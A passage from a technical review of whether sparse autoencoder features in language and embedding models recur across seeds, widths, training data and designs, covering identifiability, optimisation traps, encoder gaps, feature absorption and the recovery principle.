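Here $P_a d_i^{(s)}$ is the part of a direction from run $s$ that lies in run $a$'s subspace, and $m$ is the number of unstable features in run $s$. In the three-latent example, transfer with $r = 2$ is 1 even though no latent recurs. In GPT-2, the axes from one run fitted the unstable features of a second run almost as well as the second run's own axes did.

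This result needs a comparison with chance. If the directions were scattered evenly, any subspace of $r$ dimensions would contain $r/768$ of their squared length on average, which is 65% at $r = 500$. Real directions are not scattered evenly, and some axes may be prominent in every group of features because they are prominent in the activations. Good transfer alone therefore does not show that unstable features have a region of their own.

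In a more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier on one run to identify unstable features from their decoder directions, then applied it to another run. It did about as well on the new run as on the original. Its F1 score, which balances missed features against false alarms, was around 0.7, whereas labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. Unstable directions therefore tend to lie in the same part of the space in every run, even though no single direction is repeated.

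Researchers can also test whether a small group of latents for one concept spans the same subspace in different runs. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. For each concept, the researchers collected up to eight latents per run that fire in a similar pattern, and scored the overlap of the subspaces from 0 to 1. Random subspaces of that size would score about 0.02 at most. Groups for individual amino acids scored 0.85 when the researchers matched latents by decoder direction, but only 0.36 when they matched them by firing pattern. Both scores are far above chance, but the large difference between them means that a claim about a shared subspace depends heavily on how researchers choose the latents.

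### Twenty features in one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to cause instability. They made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features drawn at random. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on this data with several seeds.

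An SAE's input is only the sum of the active features. With eight features drawn from 100, a data point contains none of the twenty in-plane features 16% of the time, exactly one 34% of the time, and two or more 50% of the time. Two or more in-plane features add up to a single vector in the plane, and many other combinations would give nearly the same one (there are 190 possible pairs alone). The reconstruction loss measures how well the SAE reproduces the sum, regardless of which features it uses.

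The eighty unrelated features recurred in almost every run and matched the true directions almost perfectly. The twenty in-plane features had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions less well. Yet the latents learned for them spanned subspaces that were more alike across seeds than random subspaces would be.

Freedom to choose directions within the plane can't fully explain a rate as low as 0.25, however. At a threshold of 0.7, a latent in the plane matches any direction in the plane within 46° on either side, a quarter of the circle. If another run placed five latents in the plane at random, about three quarters of all directions in the plane would have a match, and with twenty latents nearly all would. Most of the latents learned for these features must therefore point partly out of the plane, probably because they mix in parts of other features. The experiment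 still supports the idea that features sharing a few dimensions are hard to recover individually.

Gerasimov and colleagues could still partly recover the true features from the data. They took data points for which only one unstable latent fired and subtracted what the SAE attributed to all the other latents. Each remainder was close to one of the true in-plane features, and they sorted the remainders into twenty clusters to estimate those features. This requires knowing in advance that there are twenty, so the method is not yet useful for a language model. They also caution that the artificial case shows one way instability can arise and does not prove that every unstable feature in a real network arises that way.

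### Concepts that are curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a related reason why several dictionaries can be equally good. An SAE represents a concept best if the network stores it as a single direction, but many concepts vary continuously or repeat in a cycle. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle, those for years on a helix, and those for colours on a curved surface. When they moved an activation gradually along such a curve, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model predicts.

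An SAE can represent a curve in two main ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of latents $S$ reconstructs every point:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the curve}$$

A group of latents can represent a curve by spanning the flat space around it, which takes no more latents than that space has dimensions (two for a circle). In tiling, each latent instead covers one stretch of the curve, as if each day of the week had its own latent. Both methods allow different sets of latents, because many pairs of directions span the same plane and a circle can be cut into pieces at many places.

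The SAEs they trained on Llama used a mixture of the two, with more latents than capture requires and considerable overlap between them. Some latents for calendar years fired on years with the same last digit, while others tracked the decade. SAEs of different designs split up the days of the week differently. Someone who looks at one of these latents in isolation could easily mistake part of a larger structure for a separate concept.

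Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains much of the instability across runs, but they did not test it by repeating runs with new seeds. They compared SAEs of different designs, which agreed only weakly on decoder directions and slightly better on activations over ordinary text. The SAEs agreed strongly on inputs chosen to lie along one known curve. Some of that agreement is expected, because any SAE that reconstructs those inputs well must have activations that change along the curve. It is also unclear whether curved concepts account for the unstable features in GPT-2, whose explanations are mostly about fragments of spelling, not days or colours.

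### A network that has learned nothing

A good test of any measure of feature quality is whether high scores disappear when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings as for the trained model. Over a wide range of similarity thresholds, the share of stable features fell sharply and most were unstable. But many features still got high explanation scores.

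Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had already found this problem with explanation scores. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights, then had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE and test the explanations. Scores for the random networks were often close to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced the input with fresh noise at every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

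The latents differed between the random and trained networks. In a random network, most fired on one particular token or a few. For example, one latent in an untrained Pythia 6.9B fires on the word "papers". A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and an SAE can detect that similarity. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average explanation score cannot show that SAEs have found something real in trained networks, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail to do so.

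Recurrence therefore provides evidence that is not available from explanation scores. The high stable share in the trained model must depend on something that GPT-2 acquired in training. If features recurred only because the SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order, they should have recurred in the random GPT-2 too. The control covers one model and one SAE design, and random networks of other kinds may behave differently.

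In their conference abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The random-network result supports using it as a null check on a whole dictionary. It gives less support for filtering out individual features, because a latent that doesn't recur can still be correctly described. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but each of these SAEs has only 16,384 latents. If most latents in the random network each detect a single token, different runs may have produced latents for different tokens. No one has tested that explanation, but if it is right, a latent labeled "papers" could be missing from nearly every other run and still fire on exactly that word.

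## Why training gives different dictionaries and what raises agreement

Two SAEs trained on the same activations may differ because training stopped at an imperfect solution, because the encoder estimates the latents' activations poorly, or because the loss doesn't constrain the weights enough. Researchers have proposed remedies for all three causes, and some raise agreement considerably. Higher agreement is better evidence if the remedy helps each run find the right features, but a remedy that only reduces the number of possible answers can raise agreement without improving the answers.

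### What it means for a dictionary to be identifiable

A dictionary is identifiable if independent training runs always reach the same directions and the same activations for each input, apart from the order and signs of the latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define this for two SAEs with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$. With unlimited data, a single matrix $\Pi$, which reorders the second SAE's latents and may flip their signs, must satisfy both conditions:

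$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon_z \ \text{ for almost every } x, \qquad \lVert D - D'\Pi^{\mathsf T} \rVert \le \varepsilon_D$$

Some pair of error bounds nearly always exists, so in practice identifiability depends on how small the bounds are. Because the definition does not mention true features, researchers can test identifiability on a real network. If two runs clearly disagree, at least one has failed to recover the true features, but both could be wrong even if they agree.

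The first condition is included because identical directions do not guarantee identical activations, as Li's altered SAE showed. Suppose both runs learn the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and each may use two at a time. The activation (2, 3) is 2 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, and also about 0.75 times the third plus 2.98 times the fourth. The two runs could therefore represent this activation with entirely different latents. Nelson and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the activations ambiguous.

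To rule out such cases, they require directions that fire together to be nearly perpendicular. Formally, for some small $\delta$,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The four directions above fail this test. Subtracting one description of (2, 3) from the other gives a $z$ that is far from zero, although $Dz$ is zero. Nobody can check every combination of latents in a real dictionary, since 4,096 latents taken 40 at a time allow more than $10^{96}$. Nelson and colleagues therefore check only combinations that arise from pairs of actual inputs. They prove that if two SAEs pass this weaker test, reconstruct well and use varied enough combinations of latents, their directions and activations must nearly match. (When they later checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, they found that one assumption about the variety of the data was too weak,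 and replaced it.)

They name three obstacles to identifiability in ordinary SAEs. Latents can add their direction but not subtract it, so a dictionary often uses two latents for a direction and its opposite. Directions that fire together may overlap too much, and the encoder may be too simple to find the best activations. They took a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per input, and added a remedy for each obstacle in turn. AbsTopK keeps the 40 largest activations by absolute value, the overlap penalty pushes co-active directions apart, and the five-step encoder repeatedly refines its estimate. In the table, "shared" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

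| Version | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: shared | Pythia 160M: error | Pythia 160M: directions | Pythia 160M: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder too | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

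On synthetic data, agreement jumps from TopK to AbsTopK partly because about half the true coefficients are negative, and an ordinary TopK latent cannot produce them. The improvement on Pythia is more convincing. Two TopK runs shared roughly 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical input, while two AbsTopK runs shared about 31, though with slightly worse reconstruction.

Choi and colleagues found much lower agreement on activations for SAEs with AbsTopK and the overlap penalty (average correlation 0.43) than for TopK SAEs (0.69). However, their score, as defined, doesn't correct for flipped signs, so two latents that fire together with opposite signs would count as a strong mismatch. The low figure may therefore be weak evidence about the method.

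### Training that gets stuck

Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. It can therefore stop at a local optimum, where no small step helps even though a much better solution exists elsewhere.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example with two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. The SAE has two latents, and only one can be active at a time. If each latent learned one feature, the error would be zero. But suppose latent 1 has the encoder row (1, 1) and the decoder direction (0.5, 0.5), while latent 2 never fires. Both features are then reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), for a total squared error of 1. No small change to the weights reduces this error, so training stays there, leaving one latent that mixes the two features and one that is dead.

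They prove that a similar trap exists for every way an encoder can group features together. Thousands of features allow a great many such groupings, so different starting weights could easily lead to different ones. The proof assumes that features are so rare that they hardly ever occur together, which is not true of the activations researchers usually study.

One remedy is resampling, which gives dead latents new weights aimed at the activations that the SAE reconstructs worst. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and found that resampling lowered the final loss. This suggests that SAE training on real networks gets stuck at a higher loss than necessary. The experiment did not compare seeds, so it doesn't show how much resampling would reduce disagreement between runs.

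Even perfect optimisation could produce different dictionaries if several had the same low loss. In one synthetic example, the loss was close to zero although none of the learned directions matched any of the four true ones. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that different dictionaries are especially likely to have the same low loss when they have more latents than dimensions, as SAE dictionaries usually do.

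Tang and colleagues use "feature anchoring", which adds a loss term that pulls some latents towards directions known in advance. On synthetic data with 1,000 true features, anchoring raised the share of unanchored features that a TopK SAE recovered from 84.9% to 87.6%. On a real network, anchoring needs labelled data. For CLIP, an image model, they used the average activation for a class of images as the known direction, and the average similarity to these class averages rose from 0.52 to 0.85. This is weaker evidence, because the class averages were both the anchors and the measure of success.

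### Encoders that work in one step

An SAE's encoder computes all latent activations in a single step. Sparse coding, an older method, holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the best activations for each input. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's activations fall short of the best ones. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and training has made full use of that flexibility.

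The shortfall comes from interference between overlapping directions. Suppose the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are both present with strength 1, so the activation is (1.6, 0.8). An encoder whose rows copy these directions gives each a score of 1.6, because each score includes 0.6 from the other feature. Different encoder rows could correct this pair, but with more latents than dimensions, no set of rows can cancel every overlap.

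Sparse coding corrects the estimate over many steps. In one common method, each step is

$$z \leftarrow \left[\,z - \eta D^{\mathsf T}(Dz - x) - \eta\lambda\,\right]_+$$

where $x$ is the activation with the learned centre already subtracted. The term $Dz - x$ is the current reconstruction error, $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty, and the bracket sets negative values to zero. In the two-direction example with no penalty, the estimates settle at the correct value of 1 each.

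*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured the gap on synthetic data with known activations. An encoder with an extra layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher in correlation with the true activations than an ordinary SAE encoder. The difference was larger on data with more features and dimensions.

Choi and colleagues suspect that this gap also makes dictionaries disagree, because training uses the encoder's estimates to update each direction. Recalculating the activations after training can't correct a dictionary whose directions are wrong. In a synthetic test with about 9,000 true features, a TopK SAE's directions had an average similarity of only 0.23 to the true ones, and the correlation between its activations and the true activations was 0.05 both before and after recalculation.

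Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), therefore uses sparse coding throughout training. For each input, it runs 30 steps of an accelerated version of the procedure above. It then re-estimates the active latents' strengths without the penalty, because the penalty would make them too small. Finally, it updates the dictionary, with an extra loss term that discourages similar directions from firing on the same input.

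Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two image models and two language models, at three widths and three levels of sparsity. They also shuffled the data between runs, which most seed comparisons don't do. On average, matched directions had a similarity of 0.84 for ConSDL and 0.73 for TopK SAEs, and matched activations had correlations of 0.78 and 0.69. The improvement was largest where ordinary SAEs agreed least. On CLIP with 12,288 latents and about 128 active, similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.78. On Pythia 160M, ConSDL's activation correlation of 0.77 was barely above the ReLU SAE's 0.76. The comparison slightly favours ConSDL and ReLU SAEs, because they chose the sparsity penalty for these two designs partly by how well the runs agreed.

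Sparse coding alone does not explain the result. Without the other two parts, it left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead on Pythia at the largest width and reached a direction similarity of only 0.29. Re-estimating the strengths raised the similarity to 0.84 and left no dead latents. No experiment tested an ordinary encoder with the same re-estimation step and loss term, so the results can't show how much of the gain comes from replacing the encoder.

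ConSDL is also slower than a TopK SAE. At the largest width on Pythia, training took 10.5 microseconds per token, compared with 1.05 for a TopK SAE, excluding the time to run the language model. Computing activations after training took about 22 times as long. Reconstruction was often similar, but for the CLIP dictionaries with 12,288 latents and about 128 active, explained variance fell from 0.96 to 0.92, which doubles the unexplained variance.

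The five-step encoder of Nelson and colleagues gave mixed evidence that poor encoders cause the disagreement between runs. On synthetic data it brought two runs into almost perfect agreement. On Pythia it gave the best reconstruction of the four versions but the worst agreement, and training took about five hours instead of four. They also froze the AbsTopK dictionaries and recalculated the activations with a separate sparse-coding method. This raised the share of active latents in common from 0.49 to 0.91 on synthetic data but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.40 on Pythia. A poor encoder was clearly the bottleneck on synthetic data, but not on Pythia.

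Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to optimisation. The contrast with ConSDL may also arise because the five-step encoder has an extra learned matrix of about 17 million weights, which can differ between runs. ConSDL has no learned encoder, so the same dictionary always gives the same activations.

### Weak constraints on the weights

If the loss permits many dictionaries, an extra penalty on the weights can favour some of them. The overlap penalty in the table is one example, and it adds almost no training time. It lowered the share of active latents that two runs had in common from 0.63 to 0.53 on Pythia, but raised it from 0.52 to 0.59 on DINOv2, an image model.

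Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler penalty, on the sum of the squared weights. Since they fixed each decoder direction's length at one, the penalty could shrink only the encoder rows. They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on layer 3 of Pythia 70M and measured agreement among "live" latents, those whose encoder row and decoder direction are at least slightly aligned.

| Among live latents | No penalty | With penalty |
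|---|---|---|
| Shared under the strict encoder-and-decoder rule | under 2% | about 35% |
| Decoder similarity above 0.7 | under 10% | about 50% |
| Average best decoder similarity | 0.32 or less | about 0.7 |

The penalty raised agreement but, with 40 latents active per token, reduced the number of live latents from all 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents still rose, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), so the higher agreement did not come only from removing latents that had no counterpart.

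A smaller SAE might have agreed just as well across seeds without any penalty. Paulo and Belrose had already found that narrower SAEs agree more, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of their gain comes from the penalty automatically setting a suitable size. They propose testing this by training an unpenalised SAE with the same number of live latents, but have not done so. If that SAE agreed equally well, the penalty would only be a convenient way to choose a width.

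The unpenalised SAEs also agreed unusually little. In the narrower TopK SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on the same model, up to 64% of latents had a close match in both other runs. A penalty may raise agreement much less when it is already high.

Losing 90% of the latents is a problem for anyone who wants broad coverage of a network's features, and some of the surviving latents were hard to interpret. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live latents from each SAE and obtained valid explanations for all 300 without the penalty but only 185 with it. Steering with the explained latents changed the model's text in the expected way in 13.0% of trials with the penalty, compared with 6.3% without it. Counting the latents without explanations as failures reduces the 13.0% to 8.0%.

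### What higher agreement proves

Agreement is easy to increase artificially. Two runs with the same seed, data and settings will normally give the same dictionary, whether or not it is a good one. Anchoring makes runs agree on the anchored latents by design, and archetypal SAEs restrict the possible dictionaries by building their directions from real activations. Such restrictions may help if they are correct, but the agreement they produce is not independent evidence that they are.

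With synthetic data, researchers know the true features, so they can check whether a method that raises agreement between runs also recovers those features better. Choi and colleagues did this in 16 settings, which varied the number of features and how unevenly they occurred. ConSDL's directions had an average similarity of at least 0.92 to the true ones in every setting. With about 12,000 equally common features, ConSDL reached 0.98, while the TopK SAE reached 0.18. In these settings, ConSDL's runs agreed because they had all learned directions close to the true ones.

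Across all methods and settings, agreement between runs correlated with recovery at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. Part of this correlation is expected, since both are higher in easier settings. It therefore doesn't establish that the method with the highest agreement in a given setting is also the most accurate.

MP-SAE, which picks latents one at a time to explain whatever remains of the activation, is a clear exception, because it agreed more across runs than the TopK SAE but recovered the true features less well. With about 12,000 features of very uneven frequency, its runs had a direction similarity of 0.60 to each other and 0.19 to the true features, compared with 0.36 on both measures for the TopK SAE. The problem was visible in MP-SAE's activations, which had a correlation of just 0.05 between runs. On the real networks, MP-SAE came close to ConSDL on directions (0.82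 against 0.84) but was far behind on activations (0.49 against 0.78), so researchers should check both.

Near-duplicate latents can also inflate agreement, because a latent is easier to match when the other dictionary contains several versions of it. When Choi and colleagues left out the loss term that discourages similar directions, ConSDL's direction similarity on Pythia rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but it fell to 0.79 after they removed duplicates. The full method had no duplicates to remove.

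Success on synthetic data may still not carry over to a real network, as the five-step encoder showed. Choi and colleagues generated their data by adding up independently chosen features with nearly perpendicular directions, which suits a method designed for sparse sums. Real features may occur together, form curves or overlap more. Choi and colleagues think such differences may explain why ConSDL's agreement was lower on real networks than on the synthetic data.

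Researchers can partly test dictionaries on real activations by using labelled concepts, since they know which inputs contain the concept even if they don't know its true direction. Choi and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks to test how well each dictionary's most informative latents could identify a concept. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. At the largest width on Pythia, the best single latent averaged 0.73 for ConSDL and 0.72 for TopK, while the best five together averaged 0.78 and 0.80. ConSDL's dictionaries agreed more across seeds, but their latents were no better overall at detecting these concepts.

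## Agreement across width, training data and architecture

Two training runs that differ only in their seed use the same loss, the same number of latents and the same activations. Changing the width, the training text or the SAE's design changes the optimization problem, so the best possible dictionary may change too. A feature that recurs despite such a change is less likely to be a product of one particular setup. But a missing match is harder to interpret, because each SAE may have learned the best dictionary for its own setup.

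The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 agreed much less when their widths differed. Between SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a near neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.7. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared an SAE of 1,536 latents with one of 768 and found such a neighbour for only 879 of the 1,536 (57%). The choice of starting dictionary also matters more when the widths differ. Under one-to-one matching, a dictionary of 4,096 latents can match at most 3% of a dictionary of 131,072, even if all 4,096 have a match.

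### Splitting and absorption

A wider SAE often has several specific latents where a narrower one has a single general latent. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would return an ideal set of features, and that narrower SAEs give a less specific summary of that set. But they found that latents from a narrow SAE could merge in a wider one, so the relationship is not a simple tree.

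*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied splitting in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, using the first letters of words because anyone can check the right answer. In one SAE, two latents detected tokens that start with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. This split does little harm, since the two latents together still cover the letter.

Absorption is harder to notice. In another of the SAEs, latent 6510 fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired so strongly that it contributed about as much of that direction as latent 6510 normally would. Ablating it damaged the network's ability to name the word's first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with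 S" component from the latent, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The network still represented the first letter of "short", but in the SAE that information was in the "short" latent instead of latent 6510.

The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction $p$, everything else about "short" has the direction $s$, and the two are perpendicular and of length one. The activation for "short" is $p + s$. In a dictionary with separate latents for $p$ and $s$, both fire at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. An absorbing dictionary replaces $s$ with $(p+s)/\sqrt{2}$, and only that latent fires, at strength 1.41. The reconstruction is the same and the penalty is lower, provided that the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short".

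Comparing directions can miss the difference between these two dictionaries. The decoder directions of their "starts with S" latents are identical, and those of their "short" latents have a cosine of 0.71. Comparing encoder rows doesn't help much either. The simplest row that responds to $p$ but not to $p + s$ is $p - s$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with $p$. At a threshold of 0.7, both latents would narrowly count as shared, even under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, although one "starts with S" latent misses a word that the other detects.

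Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU designs, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. As width grows, a general latent may therefore keep its direction but stop firing on some of its examples. Most of this evidence concerns spelling, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the same first-letter test.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs can find what they call canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they "stitched" latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. If the error falls, the added latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it rises, the narrower SAE probably already represented that information, and the stitched SAE counts it twice.

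Bussmann and Leask did this one at a time for all 1,536 latents of the wider SAE.

| Best cosine with a latent in the narrower SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

One of the 657 latents in the first row fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the narrower SAE, at a cosine of 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 latents to the narrower SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, so it had missed some features altogether. In the second row, almost a third of the latents with a close neighbour also reduced the error, so a cosine above 0.7 doesn't guarantee that a latent is redundant. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, Leask and colleagues found that the effect on the error changed direction at a cosine of about 0.4, and they lowered their threshold accordingly.

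They also found that some latents in wider SAEs each resembled several latents in a narrower one. They explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they add no information.

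Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE describes each direction as a sum of about four parts from a set of 2,304. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Absorption would produce the last of these. Given explanations of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

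On average, the parts explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so wide latents are not just sums of coarser ones. The decomposition shows that many latents in the wide SAE can be divided, but not that the network itself builds "Einstein" from these parts. Because narrow SAEs miss some features and wide ones combine features that narrow ones keep separate, Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical set.

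### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case for the opposite view. They assume that a network represents a text $x$ as a sum of "atomic" features, with at most $K$ of the $M$ atoms active at once:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its strength. From this they derive what they call the recovery principle: an SAE learns the most common atoms first, and a wider SAE keeps those and adds rarer ones. More exactly, an SAE with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

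$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{\sigma(j)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and $\sigma$ ranks the atoms from most to least common. $T(m)$ is therefore the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the $m$ most common. The constant $C$ depends on how close a match must be to count as recovery, but not on $m$ or $M$.

If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is about $1/m$ on the same scale, and the condition becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. With $C = 1$, the theorem guarantees 64 atoms for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. The number grows with width, but its share of the dictionary shrinks from 1.6% to 0.3%. The theorem therefore predicts a persistent core of features, but not necessarily a large one. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than the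 theorem guarantees.

They checked the theorems in the proof assistant Lean, so any doubts concern the assumptions. Apart from the exact sum of atoms, the main ones are:

- the atoms' directions are distinct enough for their strengths to be read back from the sum;
- the SAE allows the right number of active latents and gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss;
- any two atoms sometimes occur apart, and the strengths of atoms that occur together vary over their whole range.

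A separate theorem covers hierarchies, in which a general atom is active whenever a more specific one is. It guarantees that the SAE identifies when each atom is active, but not that it recovers the atom's direction.

### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector so that programs can compare texts by meaning. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, raising $k$ from 32 in the narrowest SAE to 128 in the widest.

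The first prediction is that many latents in a narrow SAE will have matches in every wider one. For SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions had such matches in the Gemini model and 69.4% in the Nemotron model.

The next table gives the Gemini results at three widths, together with the share of latents that had a match in an SAE of the same width trained from another seed.

| Latents | $k$ | Match in another seed | Match in every wider SAE | The same, after retraining the narrow SAE with $k = 128$ |
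|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

The rows do not apply equally strict tests, because the narrowest SAE had to match eight wider ones and the widest only two. At 32,768 latents, changing only the seed produces most of the disagreement, and comparing against wider SAEs adds little. As width increases, the share of latents that match between seeds falls steeply, but the number that match rises from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. This fits the recovery principle, in which the core grows but makes up a smaller share of the dictionary.

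The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the SAEs' directions matched. At most 15% of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, matched, and usually only about 1% did.

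Principal components are a weak standard of comparison because a small change in the data can rotate them freely among directions that carry nearly the same variance. Training with a second seed on the same texts would give a better baseline. Peng and colleagues don't report one for this width, but the seed results at 4,096 and 32,768 latents suggest that some of the mismatch would occur even if the texts stayed the same. Better support comes from the finding that latents common in both collections were much more likely to have a counterpart.

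The third prediction is that general features lost through splitting will return in a wide enough SAE. In the Gemini model, this happened to a latent for words that start with "a". The table shows how often each SAE's "a" latent fired on three groups of such words.

| Latents | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
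| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 latents had separate latents for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-", each mixing the specific prefix with the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. With room for only one latent, an SAE learns a mixture that covers the whole family. With a little more room it learns one mixture per member, and with enough room it learns the general and specific atoms separately. The dip disappeared when they raised $k$ to 128 in the narrower SAEs, so it may be due more to the limit on active latents than to width.

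### Whether the two accounts conflict

Many of the findings are compatible. Leask and colleagues started from wide SAEs and found latents that narrow ones lacked, which the recovery principle predicts. Peng and colleagues started from narrow SAEs and found that most latents survived. The two groups disagree about latents like "Einstein". Leask and colleagues expect wider SAEs to produce more combinations, whereas Peng and colleagues expect combinations to break up.

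Sparsity could explain the difference. The widest GPT-2 SAE had 128 times as many latents as the narrowest, but the average number active per token rose only from 35 to 44. Under Peng and colleagues' account, that is too few for a wide SAE, which then combines atoms so that fewer latents fire. Their control supports this only indirectly, because it raised $k$ in the narrow SAEs and left the wide ones unchanged. A direct test would retrain the widest GPT-2 SAE with more active latents and check whether "Einstein" still breaks into parts. However, raising $k$ might reduce agreement between seeds, which Paulo and Belrose found was lower when more latents fired.

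The colour-and-shape example also breaks an assumption of the recovery principle. If "blue" and "square" vary in strength separately, a single "blue square" direction can't reproduce every mixture of the two, so the SAE needs both atoms. If they always occur in the same proportion, one latent is enough. Neither group has settled which case is more common in real networks.

The two groups also studied different kinds of vector. An embedding summarises a finished text, while GPT-2's residual stream changes at every token and carries whatever later layers need to predict the next token. The 70% figure is evidence only about embeddings until someone tests residual streams, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step.

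The cosine threshold of 0.7 can hide a disagreement between SAEs or create one. It can hide one because a latent's meaning can change while its direction stays nearly the same. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "a" latent's direction has a cosine of roughly 0.9 with its counterpart in the widest SAE, well above the threshold, but the latent fires on 24% of "ab-" words while its counterpart fires on 95%.

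The opposite problem arises when a general latent lies near the average of its more specific successors, as Bussmann and Leask observed for a weekday latent and latents for single days. If $n$ directions of length one all have a cosine of $c$ with each other, their average has a cosine with each of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}$$

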